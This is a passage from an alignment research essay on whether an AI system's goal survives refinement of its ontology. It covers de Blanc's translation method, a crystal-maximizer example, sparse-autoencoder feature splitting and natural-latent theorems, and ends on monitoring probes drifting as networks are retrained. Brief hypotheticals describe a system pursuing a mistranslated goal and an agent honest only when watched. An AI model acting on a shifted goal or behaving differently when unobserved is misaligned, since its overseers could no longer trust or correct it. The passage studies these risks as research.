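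Pärnpuu also considers changes of context, in which the level of detail stays the same. An AI that drives commuters in order to help the economy might learn astronomy and conclude that one car journey has practically no effect on the universe. People can also change social concepts. "Person" once excluded slaves in some societies, and a system that had learned the concept from people's behaviour there would have learned the exclusion too.

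Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, in which the most dangerous change adds a lot of noise to the goal and is difficult for people to detect. A goal so scrambled that the AI can't influence it poses little danger, so the hardest changes aren't necessarily the most dangerous. On that view, splitting deserves more attention than dramatic failures, because a system that follows the wrong half of a concept can look normal for a long time.

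### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposed a way to translate a goal automatically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He used simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. A table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

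Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state in O₀ but none to the states in O₁. De Blanc's solution is a map φ that runs backwards, from new states to old ones. For each new state s, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states that s might correspond to. The utility of s is the average utility of those old states:

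(U ∘ φ)(s) = Σᵢ U(i) · φ(i | s)

The remaining problem is how to choose φ. De Blanc wants each model to be able to simulate the other, so he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It doesn't have to be a true inverse. Start with a new state, translate it into the old ontology, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly:

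φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ

The translated state should also lead to the same observations, so that A₀φ ≈ A₁. Both requirements apply in the other direction too. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures each mismatch between probabilities, and a search program adjusts the two maps to minimize the total.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and it settled on several different solutions. The table shows the best one. The third column gives the utilities for his goal, and the last column uses the same φ to give the utilities for a goal he didn't consider, standing on old square 3.

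| New square | Old square under φ | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would want, which is to stand at the new right end. But this case is easy because the agent can see the right end, and that observation links the old square to the new one.

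The other goal, reaching square 3, is harder to translate because old square 3 was both the third square from the left and the square next to the right end. In the longer corridor, those descriptions match squares 3 and 4 respectively. The method gives square 4 about twice the utility of square 3, so the agent would go to the wrong square if its designer had meant the third square from the left.

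The designer's reasons could not have changed this result. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so φ is the same for every goal. This makes the method general, but it also prevents the method from taking into account what a goal is for, which seems necessary to answer the carbon-14 question.

De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ontologies. He assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different sizes. He also questions his distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about which state the world is in. He hoped only to open the subject, and he doesn't establish when a good translation must exist.

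### One goal, three readings

A numerical example shows how much can depend on the choice of successor concept. Suppose a system's goal is to make as many crystals as it can. It then discovers that its concept "crystal" covered two types, A and B. Of the crystals it has handled, 90% were A and 10% were B. Making an A takes 3 units of resources, making a B takes 1, and the system has 300 units. It could carry its goal forward in at least three ways.

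| Reading of the goal | Value of one A | Value of one B | Value per unit spent on A | Value per unit spent on B | What the system makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 100 A |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 300 B |
| Weighted by past share | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100 A |

Each reading has something in its favour. Under "A only", the Bs were mistakes, like glass that had passed for diamond. "A or B" keeps everything the old concept covered. The weighted reading uses each type's past share as a measure of how typical it is. If A and B behave alike in every way the old model could predict, de Blanc's φ would map both to "crystal", which gives the "A or B" reading.

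The system's past choices can't determine which reading of its goal is correct. When crystals came in the usual mix of 90% A and 10% B, a batch of n crystals was worth 0.9n under "A only" and n under "A or B". Under the weighted reading, it was worth 0.9 × 0.9n + 0.1 × 0.1n, or 0.82n. All three values are proportional to n, so the readings rank the batches in the same order. They lead to different choices only once the system can make the two types separately.

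Choosing the wrong reading can then lose most or all of what the designers wanted. If they wanted only As, a system that makes 300 Bs gives them nothing. If they wanted both types, a system that makes 100 As gives them a third of what they could have had. The weighted reading matches "A only" here because its weight on A is above 0.75. If the past mix had been 70% A and 30% B, the system would make 300 Bs under that reading. A fourth possible reading, to preserve the actual past mix, would produce about 96 As and 11 Bs.

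High representational similarity doesn't help to choose between these readings. Suppose the old network has 100 independent dimensions of equal variance, and the new one keeps them all and adds one more that separates A from B. By the formula for linear CKA given earlier, their similarity is

CKA = 100 / (√100 × √101) ≈ 0.995

This CKA score is the same whichever reading the new system adopts. The readings differ only in the weights, (1, 0), (1, 1) or (0.9, 0.1), that a later step gives to the activations for A and B, and CKA doesn't measure those weights. Two systems could therefore have identical representations, and so a CKA of 1, while one spends its budget on 100 As and the other spends the same budget on 300 Bs.

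Convergence could even make the problem more common. If the difference between A and B is natural, all sufficiently capable systems should discover it, and each will then have to decide which crystals its goal covers.

### Feature splitting and absorption

The best-known evidence of splitting in real networks comes from sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks described earlier that learn a dictionary of features. Given activations x, a sparse autoencoder computes feature scores f, most of them zero, and uses them to reconstruct x:

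f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets negative or low scores to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², usually together with a penalty for using many features at once. Some versions instead keep only the k highest scores. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training.

Feature splitting happens when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier research in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

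Feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific feature has taken them over, is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of the S-words they tried but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired strongly instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's tendency to give the right first letter. After they removed that component from the feature, switching it off had no significant effect.

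Absorption happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few features at once. Whenever "short" applies, "starts with S" applies too, so an accurate description would use both features. But if the autoencoder adds the S direction to the "short" feature, it can reconstruct the activations just as well with that feature alone. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the autoencoder learned one unit for "0 without 1" and another that combined both directions. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

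A similar gap in a goal concept would be a serious problem. Suppose a system avoids whatever activates its concept of harm, and later develops a separate concept for one kind of financial fraud. If cases of that fraud then activated only the new concept, the system might stop avoiding them while still avoiding every other harm. But Chanin and colleagues found the gap in the autoencoder, not in Gemma, which could still spell "short". A linear probe on Gemma's activations also classified first letters better than the autoencoders' features did.

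### A larger dictionary is not a more capable model

In these studies, splits appear when researchers train larger dictionaries on the same model. Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small. The model did not change, so a split cannot show that its ontology changed. The model may have represented the finer distinctions all along, and the small dictionary may have merged them.

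Leask and colleagues also doubt that there is a correct dictionary size. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). To test completeness, they copied features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size, and adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information altogether.

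To test whether features were atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's feature directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The larger dictionary had combined several ideas into one feature, which is the opposite of splitting. This may have happened because autoencoders are trained to describe each input with few features. A dictionary with three colours and three shapes needs two features to describe a blue square, while one with all nine combinations needs only one. They concluded that no single dictionary size gives the right list of features, although they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

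Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer some support for the optimistic view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that a model builds each representation from a few members of a fixed set of atomic features. They prove that, under this and some further assumptions, larger dictionaries should recover more of the most common atomic features and keep the ones already found. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% in one model and 69.4% in the other had a close match in every larger dictionary. When they matched features by the texts that activated them, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

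Peng and colleagues also found that a general feature can disappear as the dictionary grows and return as it grows further. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for the initial letter "a" fired on 96% of the inputs starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature fired on only 24% and 34%, because separate "ab" and "ap" features fired instead. In still larger dictionaries, a general "a" feature came back. The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per input as the largest ones. They therefore suggest that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on the number of active features.

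The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Peng and colleagues measured how many of a small dictionary's features survive in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues measured how many of a large dictionary's features are new or compound. Most old features could survive even as many new ones appear. But about 30% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had no match in at least one larger dictionary, which would matter if the goal concept were one of them.

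The choice of tool matters too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method that breaks down a network's weights instead of its activations. On one small four-layer language model, it showed less feature splitting than transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation. If the amount of splitting depends on the tool, a split that one tool finds is weak evidence about the model itself.

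### Do concepts split in more capable models?

A direct test would use the same measuring tool to compare models of different ability. A few studies come close to this, with mixed results.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) compared Gemma models of different sizes on English and on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Larger models separated paraphrases from unrelated sentences more clearly, but they represented paraphrases as slightly less alike. The paper suggests that larger models may have finer features for subtle differences that smaller models miss. That would be a kind of splitting, but the evidence is a small fall in an overall score, which doesn't show which concept split, if any.

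*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found a concept that instead became clearer in a larger model. Solving a set of geography puzzles required working out an unstated intermediate concept. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a distinct mechanism for this, while the 2-billion-parameter version had a weak, noisy form of it. If a goal had used that concept, its target would have been more precise in the larger model.

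*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) comes closest to showing a concept split. Across three model sizes, larger models formed purer clusters for the same token in different contexts, but less distinct clusters for each token overall. For example, a larger model might more cleanly separate river banks from banks that lend money, but have a less distinct overall cluster for the word "bank". But a token isn't a goal concept, and few people would want a system to treat both kinds of bank alike.

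None of these three studies followed one concept, such as truth, through models of increasing ability and counted the concepts that developed from it. More capable models probably draw finer distinctions, since they can do tasks that require such distinctions. These results don't establish how often a new distinction replaces the old concept and how often the model keeps both.

### When ordinary cases stay the same

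The optimist can answer that most changes of ontology hardly matter in practice. Carbon-14 makes up roughly one in a trillion carbon atoms in nature and is expensive to produce. A diamond maximizer that counted carbon-14 as carbon would make almost the same diamonds as one that didn't.

This is a good reply, and the crystal example shows when it holds. If an A still takes 3 units to make and a B takes more, all three readings lead the system to make 100 As. The choice of reading therefore has no effect when the disputed cases take more to make than the clear ones. If a B takes between ⅓ and 3 units, the "A or B" reading leads the system to make only Bs, while the other two readings still lead it to make As. Below ⅓, the weighted reading also favours Bs. Rarity alone offers little protection, since type B made up only 10% of the old crystals and yet becomes the entire output under the "A or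 B" reading once a B takes less than 3 units.

The reply also works better for systems that can only use what already exists. A system that collects existing crystals gets roughly the usual mix under any of the readings, but one that can manufacture them chooses the mix itself. More capable systems will usually have more such control, so a goal could remain stable through many refinements and then have different effects when the system gains a new ability.

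If Peng and colleagues are right, a more detailed ontology often keeps the general concept alongside the specific ones. Their largest dictionary for one model had features for food, potatoes and hash browns. That makes premise 4 more plausible, because the old concept can be its own successor. But a general concept that survives unchanged still covers everything it covered before. In the crystal example, that is the "A or B" reading, which leads to 300 Bs. Keeping the old concept is therefore enough only if the designers wanted everything it covered.

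A cautious system could look for options that do reasonably well under every reading. Making 100 As achieves at least a third of the best possible result under each of the three readings in the table, while making 300 Bs achieves nothing under "A only". Arbital discusses having the system consult its programmers when it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. Either approach could prevent much of the damage from a split with modest drawbacks. But the system would have to notice which of its many new distinctions matter to people, and Arbital points out that a new ontology could also disrupt the concept of "programmer".

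The truthfulness example from earlier is a hard case for the optimist. On a disputed medical question, finding the true answer might take a clinical trial, while satisfying the grader might take one well-written paragraph. Like crystals of type B, false answers that satisfy the grader would then be a small part of the old examples but much easier to produce than true ones.

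## When is an old concept guaranteed a counterpart in a richer ontology?

De Blanc's method searches for a translation between two ontologies but doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a good translation must exist for a certain class of concepts. This theorem is the strongest formal support for premise 4, that a refined ontology contains an identifiable successor to the old concept.

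### Same predictions, different hidden variables

Two theories can make exactly the same predictions and have nothing in common internally, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Good predictions alone therefore might not preserve a goal concept.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂. To explain how the parts are related, each agent uses latent variables, quantities that the agent infers but doesn't observe. Alice's latents may be completely different from Bob's, but the two agents give every combination of observations the same probability:

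P_A(X₁, X₂) = P_B(X₁, X₂)

Suppose the environment is a sealed container of gas whose temperature nobody has measured. X₁ and X₂ are the exact states of the molecules in two small, well-separated regions. Temperature has two useful properties here.

The first is mediation. Once an observer knows the temperature, studying the molecules in one region reveals nothing more about those in the other. For a latent Λ,

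P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy, which means either region is enough to work out the temperature. A variable R is redundant if R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Real measurements leave a little uncertainty, so the approximate version uses the entropy H(R | X₁), which is the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains after observing X₁. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. R is approximately redundant if H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂) are both below some small ε.

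A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Mediation requires it to contain enough information, and redundancy keeps it from containing too much. A full list of the molecules in both regions would mediate, but nobody could recover it from one region alone. A constant such as the number 7 is trivially recoverable from either region, but it contains no information about how they are related.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

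The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of Λ. In the exact case, redundancy means that R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), and mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so R has only one value for each value of Λ.

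The approximate version is

H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the information that the two parts still share once Λ is known, and ε_red is the largest uncertainty about R that either part leaves.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latents mediate between the parts of the data, since a good model should explain how the parts are related. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is redundant across those parts, so Bob's latents must determine it. This holds for any mediating latents he uses, so the natural latent conditions are sufficient for translation.

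To show that the natural latent conditions are also necessary, Wentworth and Lorell point out that Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, because once Bob knows X₁, X₂ gives him no further information about it. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's concept to be a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem already assumes that her concept mediates, so the concept must be a natural latent.

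Translating Bob's latents into Alice's concept requires only that her concept satisfy redundancy and his latents satisfy mediation. If each agent has a natural latent, the translation also works in reverse, and the two latents contain the same information. Preserving a goal requires only the first direction, because the new ontology just has to determine the old concept. An old goal concept therefore doesn't have to explain everything the two parts have in common.

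### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

In the paper's numerical example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is the mediator, since the two batches are independent once Carol knows it. The median is approximately redundant, because the two batches usually have the same median. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Mediation is exact, so by the theorem the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about that median. Carol can compute the first median exactly from the first batch, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

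However, the median would be a poor natural latent, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information about the bias and the median captures less than 1 bit of that. If Carol instead recorded which tenth of the range the bias falls in, she would miss only about 1 bit of the shared information, but a single batch would leave about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the right tenth. More detailed concepts tend to be harder to recover from each part.

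A small average error can also hide complete failure in rare cases. Most of the 0.058 bits comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For the most evenly balanced of these, the median is about equally likely to be heads or tails. The goal of making coins that land mostly heads would be clearly defined for nearly every coin Carol might be given, but hardly defined at all for a nearly fair one. A system that manufactured its own coins might make many nearly fair ones.

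### The same system before and after learning

Let Alice be a system before it learns something, and Bob the same system afterwards. Suppose Alice treats temperature as a basic quantity, while Bob models individual molecules. If both make the same predictions about the two regions of gas, and Bob's variables explain everything the regions have in common, then Alice's temperature variable must be a function of Bob's variables. Physicists know this function, which is based on the molecules' average energy, but the theorem would guarantee that it existed even if nobody knew it.

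This is a substantial result for the optimist, because Alice can check her own concept for redundancy without knowing what Bob's ontology will be. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in theories nobody has thought of yet.

Still, an old concept can be a function of the new concepts without being one of them. In the proof of necessity, Bob uses raw observations as his latents. They determine the temperature, but he has no concept of it, just as nothing in Wentworth's simulated forest is marked as a tree. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a real system that can pass only limited information between its parts should tend to represent a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that mediates. This seems plausible and fits the evidence that probes transfer between models, but it isn't part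 of the theorem.

The theorem also fixes the function only for situations that the shared predictions cover. The crystals in the earlier example always came as 90% type A and 10% type B. If a and b are the numbers of type A and type B crystals in the new ontology, the old count could be a + b, a/0.9 or 10b. These formulas agree as long as the mix stays the same, but if the system makes only type B crystals, they give b, 0 and 10b. A guaranteed translation from the old data therefore doesn't settle which crystals the goal covers once the system can change the mix.

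The theorem is also not about goals. Even if a new ontology determines the old concept perfectly, the system might choose its actions by some other variable. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a way to look for the old concept in a network. If activations along some directions in the network mediate between two sets of die rolls, and either set is enough to estimate them well, then those activations encode what Alice calls the bias of the die. The same test on a goal concept would find a candidate successor. Premise 5, that the goal follows the successor, would still need a separate test.

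### When learning changes the predictions

The theorem requires the old and new systems to make the same predictions, but a system usually changes its predictions as it learns. This conflict is partly resolved because the predictions need to match only for X₁ and X₂. When the diamond maximizer discovers nuclei, it will revise its predictions about particle accelerators, but it has little reason to revise its predictions about which stones scratch glass.

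This is a good answer wherever the old model was already right, but it offers less protection where the system had the most to learn. In the truthfulness example, the old system didn't know that experts sometimes agree on false claims, so its predictions about experts and evidence would have to change.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that even a small change in a system's predictions can stop a natural latent from meeting the required conditions. In an invented example, the old system is certain that two files, each a million random bits long, are identical, so their shared content is a perfect natural latent. The new system assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to the files being unrelated. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used, the two systems' predictions differ by only about 0.0014 bits. But in the new model, reading one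 file leaves an average of about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the redundancy condition fails badly.

The old concept still works as well as it ever did in 999 cases out of 1,000, but in the remaining case "the content of the files" no longer refers to one thing. One commenter on the tiny-mixtures post questioned whether two agents trained on somewhat different data would really differ like this. Another wasn't sure that natural latents should survive every small update. A scientist may rightly adopt new concepts after one decisive experiment, but such a change is less reassuring when a goal depends on the old concepts.

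*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) shows that if a system's predictions are a weighted mixture of several hypotheses, and a concept remains approximately natural however the weights change, then the concept is approximately natural under each hypothesis separately. The concept would therefore remain approximately natural if new evidence only made the system favour one of these hypotheses over the others. But ontology refinement often introduces hypotheses that weren't in the mixture, and the result doesn't cover those.

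### A version without probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* doesn't require equal probabilities because it measures the length of computer programs instead. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised learner that favours the shortest programs that reproduce its data. In the story, one inductor is a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the other is the bartender. If the customer groups drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content, the customer may point at a blue drink and get a pink one. They need to arrive at the same categories without sharing thousands of labelled examples.

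Let x₁ to xₙ be the data describing the drinks. Both conditions have equivalents here:

- Λ mediates if Λ, together with a separate string of details for each drink, is close to the shortest description of all the drinks.
- Λ′ is redundant if Λ′, together with some details, is close to the shortest description of each drink on its own.

Write K(Λ′ | Λ) for the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ. The theorem is that

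K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where ε and ε′ measure how far the descriptions are from the shortest possible, K(x) is the length of the shortest description of the data, and O(…) means "up to a constant factor". If the customer and the bartender each find a string that satisfies both conditions, a short program can turn either string into the other.

For a system that learns, the data could be its records from before the change. Those records stay the same even if the new system makes different predictions about the future, so the algorithmic version fits ontology refinement better than the original theorem.

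This guarantee also has limits. No computer can find shortest programs in general, and many data sets have no natural latent at all. Both inductors must also use the same programming language and rely only on background knowledge that they share. A system that has learned a great deal would therefore have to set aside some of what its earlier self didn't know for the guarantee to apply.

The logarithmic term may matter too. If the shortest description of the data is a billion bits long, this term is about 30 bits times an unknown constant. That is tiny compared with the data, but a rule such as "leave out carbon-14" might fit within it.

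### Concepts that only some parts reveal

Redundancy is hard to satisfy. A single roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, so Wentworth and Lorell use larger parts, the first 500 rolls and the second 500, each of which gives a good estimate. The parts can also be different times. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of a gas in which chaos quickly wipes out everything about the molecules' earlier state except their average energy, which is therefore a natural latent between the two times. The parts can also be individual dogs, whose natural latent would be a summary of what dogs in general are like.

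However, many concepts concern only a small part of the world, and no way of dividing the world into large parts makes them visible in every part. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles such concepts better. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. A notebook on differential equations should have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that nobody has to copy the same material into two notebooks.

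*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words then comes from that topic's list, which is "cat" and "dog" for animals and "hammer" and "saw" for tools. The topic carries one bit of information, and each word carries one more once the topic is known. The table shows how many bits someone must read to learn the words in each column.

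| How the information is stored | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately, in full | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic stored for words 2 and 3 only | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic stored for all three words | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last arrangement reaches the minimum for every possible question, which makes it a perfect condensation. A latent's scope is the set of variables it helps to explain. Eisenstat proved that, for any two perfect condensations of the same variables and any scope, the latents with that scope or a wider one contain the same information in both condensations.

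*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Perfect condensation still requires redundancy, but only within a latent's scope. A concept about two of the three words must be recoverable from either of those two, but not from the third. When a condensation is imperfect, neighbouring concepts can contain some of the information about a concept, so a more general theorem bounds how well a slightly larger group of latents recovers that concept.

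In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat relaxes redundancy further. An "almost perfect" condensation needs each latent to be recoverable from enough of the variables in its scope, not all of them. If no two latents in either condensation have nearly the same scope, the latents should match one to one. If that is true of only one condensation, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. Without either assumption, a small set of latents in one condensation still determines each latent in the other.

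Matching one latent to a group resembles concept splitting, where "crystal" in the old ontology becomes types A and B in the new one. So the mathematics can allow a concept to split and still have an identifiable successor, the whole group. However, Eisenstat describes these results informally, and he would like less artificial examples than his main one, which uses sums of dice rolls. Pictures are already difficult because a tree and one of its branches may affect overlapping parts of an image at scales too similar for their latents to count as well separated.

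Condensation doesn't work for all data. Take two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so no pair shares information that could be stored once. Storing one bit for each variable takes 3 bits, although 2 would be enough because any two variables determine the third. Storing 2 shared bits would fix that, but then answering a question about a single variable would require reading 2 bits instead of 1. Demski notes that even approximately perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed.

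The algorithmic version also has a problem with biased data. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string of bits in which 70% are ones. Good compression needs only about 0.88 bits per bit of the string, but a separate notebook for each bit can't be shorter than one bit. So the condensation must either ignore the 70% pattern or group the bits together, which means more has to be read to answer a question about a single bit. The post mentions a possible fix by Eisenstat, in which the most general latent supplies probabilities for the others.

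There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner used the condensation score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models. On artificial data with known concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. The autoencoder did worse than a standard statistical method when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, because it used a separate feature for each word. Kirchner didn't test whether two good condensations of a real model find the same concepts, which is the question that matters most for premise 4.

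### Do honesty and welfare meet the conditions?

The honesty of a single statement seems to fail the redundancy condition. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to believe a claim or its opposite, and equally likely to assert either. The statement is honest if it matches the belief. As in the matching coins puzzle, knowing only the belief or only the statement gives no information about whether the statement is honest.

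A different choice of parts gives a better result. Let X₁ be 1,000 occasions on which we know what the speaker believed and said, and let X₂ be another 1,000. How often the speaker is honest corresponds to the coin's bias, and either batch gives a good estimate of it. So honesty as a lasting trait could be approximately natural. But this assumes that the speaker behaves the same way in both batches. If someone is honest only when watched, and X₁ contains the watched occasions and X₂ the unwatched ones, we can't tell from either batch how the speaker behaves in the other.

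An old concept may still have a counterpart in a richer ontology when the conditions for the guarantee fail. Honesty probably has one whether or not the theorem applies, because a system that predicts people well probably represents both what they believe and what they say, and can work out whether the two match. The harder problem is that honesty may have several counterparts. A more capable system might distinguish saying something false, misleading someone with carefully chosen truths, and repeating a claim without checking it. If the old examples rarely separated these, a translation could fit every old example and still treat a misleading truth as either honest or dishonest.

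Some aspects of welfare come closer to meeting the conditions. Severe pain, for example, can often be detected from a person's face, heart rate or later reports. Overall welfare fits the conditions less well, because income, health, mood and friendships each carry information about it that the others don't. A natural latent across all of them could contain only the information they share, perhaps a general tendency for people's lives to go well or badly. That is much narrower than welfare, and it would be hard to infer for someone who is rich and miserable.

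Condensation suits welfare better, since health and mood can be separate concepts with their own scopes. But two systems that agree on both concepts might still disagree about welfare because they weight them differently. A reviewer of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* similarly argued that the usefulness of categories in general depends partly on what an agent cares about, which the formalism leaves out.

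If a single system keeps learning, its old weights on health and mood could carry over as long as its new ontology still determines both. But if mood later splits into contentment and freedom from distress, the old weight on mood does not specify how much each should count.

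## Does a goal follow its concept while the same network keeps learning?

Premise 5 is that when a system refines its ontology, its goal moves from the old concept to that concept's successor. Testing this means following a single network as it keeps learning. The outcome depends on what connects the goal to the concept.

### Three kinds of goal pointer

The system in the truthfulness example scores each possible answer by v · f(answer). Further learning changes the representation f, and the pointer v could respond in three ways.

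| Goal pointer | What happens when the representation changes | What could keep it on target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed read-out | The pointer stays the same | The concept's direction hardly moves |
| Jointly trained read-out | Training adjusts the pointer along with the representation | Training keeps testing the goal |
| Reasoning agent | The system works out what its goal meant and acts on the answer | The system interprets its goal as its designers would |

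A probe that developers attach to monitor a model is a fixed read-out. The connections inside a language model are jointly trained, because each update changes both the early layers that build the representation and the later layers that use it. A reasoning agent must be able to describe its own goals and think about them. One system could combine all three kinds of pointer.

### Ten turns of five degrees

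Suppose later training turns the whole representation by 5 degrees at each of ten stages, always in the same plane, while the read-out stays at v. CKA and mutual k-NN ignore rotation, so both still give the original network and the final one a score of exactly 1. But the direction that carries truth is now 50 degrees away from v, and their overlap is

cos 50° ≈ 0.64

The old read-out also picks up whatever has turned towards it. If that is how informal an answer is, the score becomes

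v · f(answer) ≈ 0.64 × truth + 0.77 × informality

because sin 50° is about 0.77. Informality now counts for more than truth. Someone who compared each stage only with the one before would have seen an overlap of cos 5°, or 0.996, every time.

The damage might look modest on ordinary data. Suppose true and false answers form two round clouds whose centres are 2 standard deviations apart. A read-out along the correct direction ranks a random true answer above a random false one 92% of the time. The old read-out keeps 64% of the separation and still ranks them correctly 82% of the time. A system that searched for the highest-scoring answer could do much worse, because informality would raise the score more than truth.

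This example assumes that every turn goes the same way. In a space with thousands of dimensions, turns in random directions would be nearly perpendicular, and ten of them would leave an expected overlap of (cos 5°)¹⁰, or about 0.96. Reducing the overlap to 0.64 would take about 116 such turns. The overlap therefore depends less on the total amount of movement than on whether the movement keeps going in one direction.

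### Do real networks turn this far?

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests a close equivalent of this example. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The requests included pairs such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?", so alarming words alone weren't enough to tell them apart. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model that developers had made by training the same base model further. The reasoning model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on 800,000 examples produced with that stronger model.

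The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts from other sources. Judging by the cosine of the angle alone, the probes should have kept 82 to 86% of the separation between the two classes in the distilled models. They kept 88 to 98%, perhaps because part of the turn was into directions that don't affect the probes' scores. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts.

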